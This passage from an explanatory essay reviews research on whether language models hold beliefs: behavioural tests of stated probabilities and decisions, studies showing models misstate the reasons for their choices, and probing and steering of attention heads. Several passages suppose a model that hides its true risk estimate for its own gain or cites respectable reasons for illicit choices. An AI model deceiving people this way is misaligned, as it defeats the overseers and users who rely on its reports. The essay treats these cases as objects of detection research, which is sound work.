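should never fall as p rises. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for declining to decide and 0 for declaring the patient healthy. If the shares of these actions go from 10%, 30% and 60% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum rises from 0.25 to 0.65. The researchers don't know the real values of d, so they look for any values that work.

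Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the model's utilities, stated probabilities and decisions can show only whether these two conditions hold. A model that meets both behaves exactly as some roughly rational believer would. They say that passing only fails to refute the stated beliefs, because a sophisticated liar whose decisions matched its lies would also pass.

They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. For Llama, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15%. For the other three settings the reduction was 5–6%, and for two of those the confidence interval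 included zero. Nine combinations clearly met the monotonicity condition, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one (Llama on fever) violated it.

They also checked the models' stated probabilities against one another. If a model puts a patient's chance of being a smoker at 40%, and the chance of having the illness at 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, it should put the patient's overall chance of having the illness at 18%. The models' errors on tests like this were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on these. So a model's stated probabilities can guide its decisions fairly well without being coherent.

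A model could fail the sufficiency test without hiding what it knows, even if it has a single belief about each patient. Its stated probability and its decision may both be noisy readings of that belief, and the two together are more informative than either alone. To allow for this, researchers have to treat each answer as evidence of the belief rather than as the belief itself.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

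In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number that influences many answers, each of them noisy. (Wilder also worked on the February study.) If a model has a belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict how it responds to very different requests about that case. These are the 16 requests, with examples for a patient who may have chronic kidney disease:

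| Kind of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability judgement | 3 | Give a number from 0 to 1, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 if not. |
| Cost of errors | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient. |

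The last three examples should all lead to the same decision. If the probability of disease is z, the bet gains 4z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above 20%. The other versions use thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%. By stating the payoffs, the researchers try to hold the model's aim constant, so that differences in its decisions reflect differences in belief.

For each yes-or-no request j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

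logit Pr(yes to request j) = α_j + β_j logit(z), where logit(z) = ln[z/(1 − z)]

- z is the hidden belief about the case, between 0 and 1. It is the same for all 16 requests.
- The logit function stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that 0.5 becomes 0, lower values become negative and higher ones positive.
- α_j is how inclined the model is to say yes to this request when z is 0.5.
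- β_j is how sharply its answer depends on the belief. It has to be positive, so a stronger belief in the disease always makes a yes more likely.

The model is equally likely to output yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, and this value of z is its actual threshold for the request.

Suppose that for the request with a 20% threshold, α is 2.8 and β is 2. The model's actual threshold is at logit(z) = −1.4, a belief of about 0.20, so the model is following the instruction. For a patient with z = 0.30, logit(z) is −0.85. The right-hand side is 2.8 − 1.7 = 1.1, which gives a 75% chance that the model recommends screening. For a patient with z = 0.10, the chance is 17%.

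Suppose α is only 1.7 for the equivalent bet. The actual threshold rises to about 0.30, and the model accepts the bet on the first patient only half the time. It can therefore recommend screening and refuse the bet while holding the same belief about the patient.

A good fit would mean little if the equation were not restricted to a simple form, because a single number can in principle encode any behaviour given a complicated enough decoding rule. The scale of z also has to be fixed, and the researchers do this by assuming that the probabilities a model states scatter around z.

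### How well the hidden number predicts

Smolin and Wilder put the requests to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease:** patient data from a US health survey. The decision is whether to screen.
- **Werewolf:** transcripts of games between frontier models, as seen by a player who isn't a werewolf. The decision is whether to vote out a particular player.
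- **Social science:** descriptions of survey experiments with two conditions. The model has to judge which condition produced the higher average outcome and, for example, which deserves a follow-up study.

For each model and domain, they fitted the equation on some cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgements. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is the same as AUROC when the answers are yes or no. Highly capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible relation between belief and answer, made no detectable difference.

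For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success of the full set of answers, which supports measuring belief by asking. Framing also mattered less in the strongest model, whose actual thresholds were closest to the instructed ones. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

A harder test is to predict requests of a kind left out of the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one rule for all thresholds, bets and error costs:

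logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the request implies, and α and β no longer depend on the request. They fitted the rule on two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. The AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but the predictions became much worse for weaker models, so an observer would have to learn how each weaker model behaves in each setting.

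They also repeated a version of the February sufficiency test, using the inferred belief instead of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond the inferred belief. This is encouraging, but the comparison is not quite fair because they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

Every request included an instruction to reason in writing before answering, so the model could write "the risk is about 15%" and compare that figure with the threshold. Much of the agreement among the 16 answers may come from the model working out a similar estimate each time, and the results don't show that it had a belief about the patient before it began to write.

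### A belief that forms during reasoning

To find out how much the reasoning contributes, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without being asked for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

They divided the variation in the answers to each case into variation between pieces of reasoning and variation among answers that followed the same piece:

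share due to reasoning = variance between pieces / total variance

If the average answers for different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after the same piece also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share of variance due to the reasoning is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. The measured shares were typically around 0.5, so two runs of the same model, given the same facts, can reach different beliefs just because they reasoned differently.

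In a follow-up, the researchers gave the models all 16 requests after each piece of reasoning. Answers given after one piece helped to predict answers given after another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same piece. Part of the belief is therefore general to the model and part is specific to the conversation, which makes it harder to say whose belief a researcher is measuring. A probe that reads activations at the end of the patient's description, before any reasoning, could at best detect the general part.

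### Good predictions, wrong reasons

Capable models seem able to report how probable something is, but they are less reliable when they report why they made a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For example, two drugs could differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients adhere to the treatment, and the model had to choose the one that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. The model then named one attribute as the most important to its choice.

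Freedman and Toni used past choices to estimate a weight β for each attribute. Each attribute contributes βd to the choice, where d is the difference between the two options on that attribute. They call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice the driver of that choice.

| Attribute | Weight (β) | Drug A minus drug B (d) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
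| Safety | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Durability | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |

In this invented case, the contributions add up to 2.6, which gives a 93% chance of choosing drug A, and the driver is safety.

Across four families of fairly small models, this method predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the model named the attribute that drove its choices only 61.0% of the time. When asked in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, it gave that attribute the top score about as often (61.3%).

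Some of the mismatches are close calls. In a related comparison based on the models' actual choices, the models named a different attribute 42% of the time when the top two contributions were closest and 11% when they were furthest apart. "Mattered most" is also ambiguous. A model that answered "efficacy" in the example would be naming the attribute it generally weights most, which isn't unreasonable.

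The best evidence that the models were sometimes wrong about their reasons comes from changing the options. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute a model named as its reason wasn't the one driving its choice. Removing the information about the driving attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with only 36% when they removed the named attribute instead.

This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities are informative. A model can estimate a patient's risk well but explain its decision poorly, as people often do. The models in this study were also weaker than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's. And the weights may be closer to priorities than to beliefs, although a model told to maximise patients' outcomes could weigh safety heavily because it believes safety affects them most.

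The result bears directly on Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a model that recommends job candidates for illicit reasons but cites respectable ones. Researchers could expose such a model without reading its activations, by changing a candidate's apparent race and checking whether the recommendation changes. But they would have to suspect race first, because this method can only find the influence of attributes that someone has thought to vary.

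### What behaviour can establish about the criteria

Of the four criteria, uniformity gets the most support from the behavioural results. A rule linking belief to action, fitted on kidney disease and Werewolf, also worked for social science experiments. This uniformity concerns how answers relate to one another, so it differs from the kind Herrmann and Levinstein describe. A model could use a separate mechanism for each subject and still follow the same rule in all three.

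The support for coherence is more limited. The strongest models treat equivalent thresholds, bets and costs alike, which is like giving rewordings of a sentence the same score. But none of the 16 requests concerns a negation or a conjunction, so Smolin and Wilder's data can't be used to calculate a distance from coherence. When Yamin and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities were consistent with each other, the models did poorly.

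On the test of use, both studies show that a reported or inferred belief predicts decisions, but not that it causes them. The same facts about a patient could produce the stated probability and the decision separately. In the steering experiments, by contrast, researchers changed the supposed belief and kept the question the same.

The method that infers a belief from 16 answers does not depend on accuracy. A model with consistent but false ideas about kidney disease would do as well as one with true ideas, so the method avoids the accuracy criterion's problem with false beliefs.

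### Does a belief need an inner representation?

A simple risk calculator could pass these behavioural tests by computing each patient's probability of kidney disease, reporting it when asked, and comparing it with whatever threshold the request implied. Few people would say the calculator believes anything. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

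Wilder, in a separate essay, agrees that being predictable isn't enough to have beliefs. He adds that we can explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so we need a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together. Interpretationists take this approach, which explains why the equation linking belief to action has to be so simple. A calculator that satisfies the equation might then count as a very limited believer. Interpretationists can accept this, but most people would want belief to require more.

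In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel requires more for belief, but not any particular inner machinery. He is a dispositionalist. On his view, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on indefinitely. The calculator has hardly any such dispositions.

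Schwitzgebel uses two imagined cases to argue that belief depends on dispositions to act, think and feel, rather than on internal structure. In the first, an alien with a completely different internal structure sees an advert for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and goes on to act, think and feel as we would if we found them hideous. It seems natural to say that the alien believes they are hideous. In the second, a creature's internal structure is as much like ours as possible, but it has no tendency to avoid the dungarees or criticise anyone who wears them, so it seems wrong to say that it finds them hideous. A further reason is that we care what people believe mainly because we care what they will do, feel and infer. Some philosophers object that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would be an account of belief in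 humans or mammals, and would give us no basis for deciding whether an AI system or an alien has beliefs.

His own account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. For such systems he suggests the term "belief*", which does not require consciousness. A language model believes* a claim if it reliably asserts the claim when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and continues to do so unless it gets contrary evidence. In early 2025 he thought models met these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt.

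Models have improved since then, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best ones come closer to meeting these conditions. But those results come from tests of single decisions, and much of what Schwitzgebel requires concerns how a model draws inferences and keeps to a claim over time.

Defenders of inner representations can reply that behaviour doesn't distinguish a believer from a good enough liar. Suppose two models both state that a patient's risk is 5% and decline every bet that would be unwise at that risk. One represents the risk as 5%, while the other represents it as 60% and hides this because it would benefit from a missed diagnosis. Only the first believes what it says, but both get the same results on every behavioural test.

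Schwitzgebel's view can account for this case, because dispositions include what a system would do in situations that never arise. If the second model would order treatment once it had nothing to gain from hiding the risk, it lacks the dispositions of someone who believes the risk is 5%. This seems to me a good defence of dispositionalism as an account of what belief is, but it doesn't help a researcher who can run only a limited number of tests and may not think of the one that would reveal the difference. Reading the activations might show that the model is lying without recreating the situation in which it would act differently. A dispositionalist can therefore have as much reason as anyone else to use probes, and would treat the results as evidence about untested dispositions.

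### What probing owes to behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that the dependence also runs the other way, because researchers can't interpret what they find inside a model without first studying how it behaves in many settings. They draw on a dispute in neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that birds fly. They would have to see birds flap their wings before it made sense to ask what feathers contribute to flight.

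Their more detailed example is the weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field it produces. Scientists had studied its responses by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow, local ones. After switching to narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they might otherwise have missed.

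Probing has had similar problems. In the Othello model, researchers get very different results depending on whether they label pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. In the retraction study, researchers could interpret the probe as reading a momentary belief only because it predicted what the model went on to do.

Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to come first, but that doesn't mean it should always override other evidence. People calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where they already know the temperature, and then trust it over their own sense of how warm a room is. Similarly, if a probe matched a model's behaviour wherever researchers had good reason to think the model was honest, it could be worth trusting where they had reason to think the model was lying. They would still be extrapolating, and the model might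 represent things differently when it lies.

The two approaches would support each other most if researchers applied both to the same cases. Smolin and Wilder suggest that behavioural results can specify what an internal mechanism would have to explain. Researchers could look for a direction in a model's activations that matches the hidden number z, then steer along it without changing the description of the patient. If the direction represents the belief, all 16 answers should shift together. In the worked example, moving z from 0.30 to 0.10 should lower the chance of a screening recommendation from 75% to 17%, lower the stated probability to around 10%, and make the model less likely to bet. A direction that only made the word "screen" less likely need not change the stated probability by the matching amount.

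## One study that applies all four criteria

Most experiments on belief in language models test one or two of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) designed a single study around all four. They trained linear probes on whole-layer activations and on the outputs of single attention heads within layers. They call the probes "controlled", presumably because they checked them against control tasks with random labels.

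Their abstract gives a measure and a verdict for each criterion:

| Criterion | What they measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How sensitive the probes are to truth | strong in large models |
| Use | Whether steering along the probes' directions changes later behaviour | it does so reliably |
| Coherence | Results from calibrated probes and from tests across datasets | moderate |
| Uniformity | Whether training on diverse data gives a truth direction that holds across subjects | it does |

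The abstract contains no numerical results and doesn't name the models or datasets, so readers can't tell from it how "strong" or "moderate" compares with the results of other studies. It also doesn't mention a comparison with random steering directions. Mendozza and Søgaard describe the results for single heads as particularly encouraging.

### What an attention head does

Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of the value vectors of that token and the earlier ones, using attention weights that add up to 1.

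Suppose a head is at the full stop of "Paris is in France." It gives "Paris" a weight of 0.6, "France" a weight of 0.4 and everything else zero. If their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head's output is

z = 0.6(1, 0) + 0.4(0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

The layer multiplies each head's output by a matrix that converts it to the size of a full activation, then adds the results to the activation x that came into the layer:

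x + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + Wₙzₙ

The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. A probe on a whole layer reads this total, while a probe on a head reads only that head's output, z. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 entries and a head's output has 128.

A head's output could therefore show truth more clearly than the total, where many other contributions may obscure it. The weights also show which words the head used. Researchers probe a head by training an ordinary linear probe on its output. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) did this for every head, using pairs of responses that differed in truthfulness but shared style, logic and length. It used other pairs to probe for style, then selected the heads with the best probes for each property. The two groups overlapped, so a head that carries information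 about truth may also carry information about style.

### Choosing among a thousand heads

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Suppose researchers test a probe on each head with 100 statements, half of them true, and every probe's answers are random and independent. The best probe will still get about 66 right. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a head with one set of statements and scoring its probe on another.

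A head can also score well on new statements without being a good place to intervene. *LocUS* (2026) found high probe scores spread widely across heads and layers in nine combinations of model and task. *RealControlBench* (2026) tested a method that steers only the heads with the best probes, on simple instructions about form such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed phrase. For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect probes, so the choice among them depended on how the method broke ties. Steering the chosen heads produced the right ending 0.0% of the time.

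The probes' task may have been easy, because many heads can contain cues to an instruction about form at once. Truth is probably harder to detect. But the task could also be easy for simple statements about cities, where near-perfect probes are common, so a head that does well on accuracy needs its own test of use.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) used the opposite order. It first looked for heads that affect behaviour by setting each head's output to zero and measuring the change in the probability of the reference answer. It ranked the heads by how much more zeroing them damaged one family of tasks than any other, and only then checked whether the important heads contained readable information about the task. This avoids selecting a head just because a probe can read it. As the title indicates, heads that passed several such tests still failed a test of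 transfer.

### Did one vector pass all four tests?

Herrmann and Levinstein require a single representation to meet all four criteria. If one vector tracks truth and another influences the model's decisions, reading the first may not help predict what the model will do. For example, the first vector might correctly represent a claim about a job candidate as false while the second leads the model to recommend hiring the candidate on the basis of that claim.

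It isn't clear from the abstract whether Mendozza and Søgaard required the same vector to pass every test. They steered along the directions of their probes, which connects use with accuracy if these were the same probes that did well on truth. Coherence and uniformity are harder to connect.

Calibration can leave a probe's direction unchanged. If the original probe computes s = w·x + b, a common calibration method fits two new numbers, m and c, and uses σ(ms + c) as the score. This changes the scale and the cut-off, but the weights still point the same way as long as m is positive. Training on more diverse data, however, normally produces new weights. If the probe that met the uniformity criterion came from this retraining, researchers would have to repeat the tests of accuracy, coherence and use on it, because the most general direction may be one that the model hardly uses, as in Ying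 and colleagues' steering experiment.

A probe can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a probe gives ten claims a score of 0.8, and eight of them are true, so two of their negations are true. It gives five of the negations, including the two true ones, a score of 0.4, and the other five a score of 0. The probe is perfectly calibrated, because the share of true statements at each score equals the score. But the scores of each claim and its negation add up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1, so every pair is incoherent. Calibration makes it reasonable to treat the scores as probabilities, though researchers still have to check that they follow the rules of probability.

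Testing a probe across datasets might provide that check, depending on the datasets. If the probe transfers from statements to their negations or conjunctions, that is some evidence of coherence. If it transfers from statements about cities to statements about chemical elements, that is evidence of uniformity, and counting it as evidence of coherence too would use the same result twice.

A direction d in an attention head's output has fewer entries than a direction in the residual stream. But moving the head's output along d adds a multiple of Wd to the residual stream, where W is the matrix that maps that head's output into the stream. Researchers can therefore test Wd in the same way as the whole-layer probe.

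*Video-Only ToM* (2026) trained a probe on each attention head of models that answer questions about what people in videos believe. The same heads were sensitive across several tasks, but within a head the activations for "true" and "false" spread over more than one direction. The researchers intervened on the same heads for every task but computed a separate direction for each task. So finding belief-like behaviour in the same heads doesn't establish that the model uses the same vector across tasks.

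### Four partial successes

An invented example shows how a study could find evidence for every criterion without finding a belief-like representation. The study tests four vectors and sets these pass marks:

- **Accuracy:** at least 85% correct.
- **Coherence:** an average distance from coherence of at most 0.05.
- **Uniformity:** a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the best and worst subjects.
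- **Use:** steering changes the probability of the relevant decision by at least 0.30 more than a random push of equal size.

| Vector | Percentage correct | Distance from coherence | Gap between subjects | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **92** | 0.20 | 25 | 0.03 |
| B | 55 | **0.02** | 18 | 0.04 |
| C | 66 | 0.19 | **3** | 0.02 |
| D | 60 | 0.22 | 21 | **0.60** |

If the researchers report only the best result in each column, they can truthfully write that they found 92% accuracy, nearly perfect coherence, a gap of only three points between subjects and a large effect on decisions. A reader could easily take this to describe one representation, although no vector passed more than one test. Vector A may track truth mainly in a few subjects, and B may track the opinions of someone consistent but often wrong. C is equally mediocre in every subject, and D might represent a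 tendency to choose a particular option.

A fifth vector with 86% correct, a distance of 0.04, a gap of four points and an effect of 0.35 would pass all four tests. It would be much better evidence of a belief-like representation than the other four together, but a report of the best result for each criterion would omit it. Averages over many heads could also hide the problem, since an average can be fairly good on every criterion even if different heads do well on each one.

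Vectors like D exist. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. One task was to name an object's colour. The vectors steered most of the six models, with success rates from 0.48 to 0.90. Probes ranked the right colour among their ten most likely answers in at least 82% of cases, but this doesn't show that they found it in the activations, because there were only about eight colours and control probes did just as well. No decoder the researchers tried recovered information about the particular object's colour, so successful steering doesn't guarantee that a decoder will work, although a better one might still find the information.

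The one representation that must pass all four tests can span several heads. Each head might carry only part of a belief and not do well alone. Researchers could join the heads' outputs into one long vector and train a single probe on it. They would need to choose the heads and the probe's weights before the final tests, then use those weights to steer the whole group. If they could choose different heads for each criterion, they would no longer be testing a single representation.

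Two vectors might also belong to one process. Suppose A is in a late layer and D in an earlier one. Researchers could push along D and check whether A's score changes, then set A's score back to its original value and see whether the decision returns to normal. If both happened, A would lie on the path from D to the decision, and researchers would have reason to test the two as one larger representation. Removing A alone and finding no effect would be less informative because, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues, ablating a single direction doesn't test whether it is necessary.

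### From a vector to a propositional attitude

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes under some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a propositional attitude as a relation between a thinker and a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo's belief that the Earth moves and Pia's hope that it will rain. Philosophers disagree about what these attitudes are, and some doubt that there are any.

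The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a mental state of a given type is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Mendozza and Søgaard don't define the minimal version in their abstract, but the name suggests that a state needs to play only a core part of the usual role.

Friedman and Duede set out the general form of this kind of inference, though they are critical of how researchers apply it. Researchers take a candidate state R and a set of functions F that characterise belief. If R performs those functions, they conclude that the model has beliefs. Applied to this study, the argument needs three premises:

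1. Any state that performs the functions in F is a belief.
2. The four criteria capture the functions in F.
3. Some state R in the model meets the four criteria to a high enough degree.

The experiments can directly support only the third premise. The results are favourable on accuracy and use, favourable on uniformity when the training data are diverse, and weaker on coherence. The premise is also about a single state, R, so the argument works only if the same vector passed every test. If four different vectors, A to D, each passed only one test, no single vector would perform all four functions.

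The first premise is philosophical. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion. The second premise is also mostly philosophical, and it seems more doubtful than the first, even for a functionalist. A belief's role usually includes what produces and changes it as well as what it does, and none of the four criteria directly tests whether a model revises the supposed belief when it gets new evidence. A minimal functionalist can leave revision out of the role, but then has to explain why a state that never responded to evidence would still be a belief.

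Part of a belief's role can be its effect on other mental states, such as desires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment in which researchers varied both whether smokers' cigarettes contained nicotine and whether the smokers believed they did. The belief affected their cravings more than the nicotine did. A test of use that measures only a model's answers would miss effects like this. To detect them, researchers would also need to identify states in the model that play the role of desires.

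A perfect truth direction would give "Paris is in France" and "Seven is larger than two" the same score, since both are true. The score could therefore show at most that the model accepts a sentence, and other parts of the activation must determine which proposition it accepts. To test whether the score is connected to a particular proposition, researchers could push only the sentence about Paris towards falsity, then ask the model to plan a trip to France and to compare some prices. If the model left Paris out of the trip but still compared the prices correctly, that would be good evidence that it had stopped accepting the proposition about Paris. If its answers on both tasks changed, that would suggest a more general effect, such as a tendency to reject whatever it had just read.
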